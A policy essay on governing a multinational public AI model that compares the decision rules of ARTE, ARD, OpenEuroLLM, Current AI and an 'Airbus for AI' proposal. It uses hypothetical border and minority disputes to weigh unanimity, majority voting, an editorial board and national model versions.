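ARTE's members are two companies, ARTE France and ARTE Deutschland, so governments don't vote directly. Under ARTE's *Contrat de formation* (1991), as amended to 2006, each company provides half of the money and has six votes, which it must cast together. Major decisions need three quarters of the votes, and ordinary ones need a majority. Since six out of twelve is not a majority, either company can block any decision of the members' assembly, from the budget to the principles for programmes.

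Both companies must also approve the election or dismissal of the four managers, who serve four-year terms. The companies take turns proposing the president. State Media Monitor's *ARTE France* page lists Heike Hempel as president since January 2025, with Bruno Patino, who runs ARTE France, as vice-president.

Individual programmes follow a different rule. A programme conference has six voting members: two from the joint centre in Strasbourg and two from each national company. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes of those present. If everyone attends, that is four votes, so the two French members can't block a German documentary on their own. Once the conference approves the documentary, the German company makes it independently and keeps the rights. The centre's programme director may refuse the finished film only if it departs from the agreed specification, and must first give the makers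 a chance to fix it.

So each country has a veto over the institution but not over individual programmes. A shared model could work the same way. Any member could block a change to the founding treaty, but none could block individual answers from the model.

De Villepin asked who would check that ARTE followed its own rules once the French regulator had no say. The contract holds the managers responsible for what ARTE broadcasts, but it provides no outside body to hear complaints about them. A shared AI body would need one, because excluding every national regulator could leave users with nowhere to complain.

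The treaty also doesn't stop France from reorganising or underfunding the French half. When parliament was debating a reform of public broadcasting, the government proposed a clause requiring respect for the treaty's guarantees (Assemblée nationale, *Amendement n° AC217*, 2024). MPs adopted the same wording in committee a year later (Bannier, Balanant and colleagues, *Amendement n° AC890*, 2025).

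### ARD: regional stations with a way out

Each of ARD's nine regional broadcasters is set up under one state's law or a treaty between several states. Each has a council that elects its director-general, and no national minister appoints anyone. The same household levy funds all nine, so one state, Saxony-Anhalt, was able to hold up funding for all of them in 2020.

The regional broadcasters supply programmes to a joint national channel, but a station that objects to one can show something else in its own region. In 1977 Bavaria's broadcaster did this with *Die Konsequenz*, Wolfgang Petersen's film about a love affair between two men, while viewers in the rest of Germany saw it. The opt-out kept Bavaria from censoring the film for the whole country, but it let the broadcaster withhold it from gay viewers in Bavaria, who probably had the most reason to want it shown.

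A state can also use the threat of leaving to reopen a shared broadcaster's founding terms. In 1978 the Christian Democratic government of Schleswig-Holstein gave notice on the treaty behind NDR, the broadcaster it shared with Hamburg and Lower Saxony, after complaining of left-wing bias. NDR survived, and in 1980 the three states signed a new treaty that gave each of them more regional programmes.

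### OpenEuroLLM: twenty partners and a deadline

OpenEuroLLM is a project rather than an institution. The EU pays just over half of its budget, and the partners and national agencies provide the rest. According to Heise's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse*, Charles University shares the leadership with Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chipmaker AMD now owns. A rule against foreign influence would therefore have to start with Silo AI's role in leading the project.

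An Open Strategic Partnership Board includes open-source developers, lawyers and experts on language models, some of them from outside the EU. *OpenEuroLLM*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Hajič, 2025), describes the board's role as advisory. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* page schedules the report on the board's advice for 31 January 2028, the day the final models are due. The board can give advice earlier, but its report will come too late to change the models.

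Hajič's presentation makes each release depend on evaluation results but doesn't specify who judges them. *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) requires partners to give each other 30 days' notice before publishing their work, to avoid conflicts over intellectual property or confidential material. It sets no voting rule for releasing a model. Partners in EU projects usually settle such rules in a private agreement. A common template lets them decide by a two-thirds majority and lets any partner veto a decision that would seriously harm its own work or legal rights. These terms protect the partners from each other, but they don't tell the public who approved a release.

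The computing centres may have more practical power than the advisory board. Five European supercomputing centres are partners, and in 2025 the project received 3 million processor-hours on Leonardo in Italy and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that the project has since secured time on four large machines until it ends, but still needs more for the final models. The team has written its software to run on different machines so that the project doesn't depend on one centre. This also makes it harder for one country to stop the training by withdrawing its computer.

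The partners have already had to decide how much training data each language gets, a decision that could easily have become political. About 80 per cent of the data for Prelude, the project's experimental model, is English, computer code and mathematics, according to OpenEuroLLM. The rest covers the project's 36 initial target languages. The team trained a range of small models to find a mix that works well, which is better than dividing the data by votes or contributions. But an experiment can't determine how much English performance the model should give up to improve its Latvian.

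Choosing the model's values has caused less trouble so far, because the consortium mainly promises base models for others to adapt. It also plans post-trained versions, but mostly to test how usable the base models are. Whoever turns a base model into a public chatbot will have to decide how it answers political questions, and they may have no connection with the consortium.

One partner, the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), could outlast the grant. It is itself a group of states, seventeen according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024) lets it own property and sign contracts, and sets no end date. After January 2028, it could look after the models and their name and handle complaints about them, if its members agreed to pay.

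### Current AI and an Airbus for AI

Current AI, a non-profit launched at a Paris summit in early 2025, combines public and private money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that France contributed 100 million euros, and that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google's DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also contributed. Current AI has secured more than $400 million in commitments and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

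Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, calls the backers funders, not investors. They expect no profit, which removes one reason to interfere. But Current AI still has to find about 84 per cent of the money it wants, so existing backers can influence it by hesitating over the next payment. Having several kinds of backer helps only if Current AI could keep operating without any one of them. DeepMind's parent company also sells the kind of AI that Current AI wants to offer an alternative to.

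*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company instead, modelled on the aircraft maker that France, Germany, Britain and Spain built up to compete with Boeing. Countries such as Canada, Japan and Switzerland would combine their existing laboratories and companies to pretrain models and sell access to them. A national organisation in each country would then post-train, own and run that country's version. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also recommends pooling pretraining among middle-sized powers.

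Tan and colleagues think consortia like OpenEuroLLM pursue too many research agendas to make a product people use. They would start with four laboratories rather than twenty, let managers decide according to customers' needs, and give no country a permanent quota of the work. By contrast, the Franco-German broadcaster ARTE entitles each side to half of every type of programme. Fixed halves suit a television schedule because it consists of separate hours, but countries can't usefully divide a training run that way.

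The proposal is less convincing on political control. Tan and colleagues warn that governments will favour their own companies, but hope that a clear product and a shared mission will limit this. They leave the legal form open, with options from a merger to a cooperative. Governments would also be important customers, so an organisation that follows its customers' needs could end up doing what ministers want.

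A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) recommends shared infrastructure over "intricate treaties" and offers Apertus as an example. Another example is Public AI's website, which hosts models from several countries whose builders don't have to agree on anything. Hosting models together is the quickest way to start, but each country still pays for its own pretraining. Any group that pools that cost will need rules for handling disagreements.

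In the table, a dash leaves the point open.

| Body | Who can change the content or values | Who can stop a programme or release | What a departing member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTE | Both companies together | Three of the six conference members, for one programme | Rights to its own programmes |
| ARD | Each station, for its own programmes | Each station, in its own region | Its own station |
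| OpenEuroLLM | Whoever does the post-training | –; computing centres can delay training | A copy of the published weights, like anyone else |
| Current AI | – | –; funders can withhold new money | – |
| Airbus for AI | National organisations, for their own versions | – | Its own version |

### A contested bay and an unrecognised minority

Imagine that ALT-EDIC's seventeen states owned a shared model and had one vote each. Two of them, Slovenia and Croatia, dispute a bay that Slovenes call Piran and Croats call Savudrija. Croatia withdrew from arbitration over the bay in 2015, after recordings revealed improper contact between the arbitrator Slovenia had chosen and a Slovenian official. The tribunal gave Slovenia most of the bay in 2017, but Croatia rejects the ruling. Suppose the model's output states that the tribunal settled the border, and Croatia objects.

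Greece, another member, officially recognises a Muslim minority in Thrace but not a Turkish one, although many people in that minority call themselves Turkish. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated freedom of association by dissolving the Turkish Union of Xanthi. If the model referred to a Turkish minority, Greece might object to that as well. Unlike either side in the dispute over the bay, the minority has no government to vote for it, because Turkey is not a member.

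A unanimity rule can help either the states that want to keep an answer or those that want to change it, depending on what needs the vote. If all seventeen states must agree to change an answer, Slovenia can keep the present wording and Greece can't remove the word "Turkish". If they must all agree to release a new version, Croatia and Greece can each block it until the others accept their changes. The other fifteen governments might well agree to drop "Turkish" from the description of roughly 100,000 people in Thrace in order to get a better model.

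Vetoes also cause delay even when no state is using them to bargain. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a release, two states would both accept it 90 per cent of the time, but all seventeen would do so only 42 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42). ARTE's contract addresses this problem by guaranteeing a veto only to the two founders, though any new members would also get votes.

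A **majority vote** is much faster, since nine states could deal with both complaints in one meeting. But governments would vote with their own disputes in mind. The model might present a tribunal's ruling as final for one bay and as one side's opinion for another, and the wording could change again after elections in two or three countries. The people in Thrace would be no safer than under unanimity, because few governments would annoy Greece on their behalf, and those that avoid discussing their own minorities would be the least likely to do so.

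An **independent editorial board** would decide instead of governments. Its members would serve fixed terms and have the same protection against early dismissal that the European Media Freedom Act gives the heads of public broadcasters. Anyone from a country in the dispute would step aside. The board would first write a general rule. For borders, the rule might require the model's answers to include any court or tribunal ruling, who rejects it and why, and both names for the disputed place. For minorities, it might require both the legal category and the name people use for themselves.

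Under these rules, Croatia would win part of its case, because the word "settled" leaves out its rejection of the ruling. The model's answer would still have to say that the tribunal gave Slovenia most of the bay. Greece would get a sentence on its legal position, but the word "Turkish" would stay. The developers would then check the answers in Croatian, Slovenian and Greek, since a model can follow a rule in one language and break it in another. They could also test more broadly for prejudice. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a test set for bias against minority groups from a project on Germanic languages, though other languages would need their own test sets.

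A board would take a few weeks to decide, longer than a majority vote but probably much less time than seventeen governments with vetoes would need to agree. It would be the most consistent of the four arrangements. It would protect minorities only if associations and individuals, not just governments, could complain to it. The main risk is that a government that lost a dispute would cut its contribution, so members should commit their money for several years before any dispute arises.

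**National versions** would let Croatia and Greece post-train the common base model as they liked. This is similar to ARD's opt-out, and it is quick because nobody else has to agree. But pupils in Piran and a few kilometres away in Croatia might get opposite answers from what both schools regard as the same public model. National versions also offer the least protection to a minority in dispute with its own state. The Greek government would decide how the Greek version described people in Thrace, just as Bavaria's broadcaster decided what gay viewers in Bavaria could watch.

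Open weights reduce this problem a little, because people in Thrace could use another country's version if it worked well in their language. Countries with separate versions would also still have to decide what text to train the base model on, and state media can supply a large share of the text in small languages.

National versions are also expensive. The earlier five-year budget for an imaginary Swiss body included 26.5 million francs for the main training run and 11 million for post-training. If seventeen countries shared one main run instead of each doing its own, they would save 424 million francs in total. If each then did all its own post-training, together they would spend 176 million more than if they shared that too.

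### Dividing the decisions

The best arrangement probably combines these rules. Unanimity suits the founding treaty, which should rarely change. A two-thirds majority, or twelve of the seventeen states, could approve budgets and training plans. The editorial board would decide how the common version answers, and governments would have no vote on its rulings or on releases. Each country could make a national version, under a different name and with its changes published, as long as the common version stayed available to everyone there. Greece, for example, could then use its own wording without imposing it on anyone.

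A shared body should also name one director who is responsible for the common version, as ARTE's contract names its managers, and one regulator to which users in any member country can complain. OpenEuroLLM's publications carry a notice that the consortium is solely responsible for their contents, but a consortium of twenty members is hard to contact.

### Leaving

ARTE makes it hard for its two member companies to leave. A member may withdraw only for a particularly serious reason, such as a lasting breakdown in cooperation or the loss of the broadcasting fees it needs. If the members can't find a solution within three months, the withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year, once the departing company has met its obligations. That company remains liable for earlier debts, and ARTE would dissolve because only one member would be left. The states behind the treaty can leave more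 easily, since after the first three years any of them could end its participation with a year's notice.

A state that leaves a shared open-weight model can't take the only copy, but it can withdraw its money, staff and computing time. Its threat to leave would be strongest halfway through a training run, so the treaty should let a withdrawal take effect only after the current run has finished. A national archive could take back the texts it had lent, much as ARTE's members keep the rights to their programmes, but the weights would still reflect what the model had learned from them.

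If ALT-EDIC closes, its members can divide its remaining assets in proportion to their contributions or transfer them to another body that continues the work. For a shared model, the treaty should require the transfer, because nobody could maintain the model if the unpublished test questions, the complaint records and the right to the name were split among seventeen governments. A government that withdrew could release its own version immediately, but would have to use a different name.
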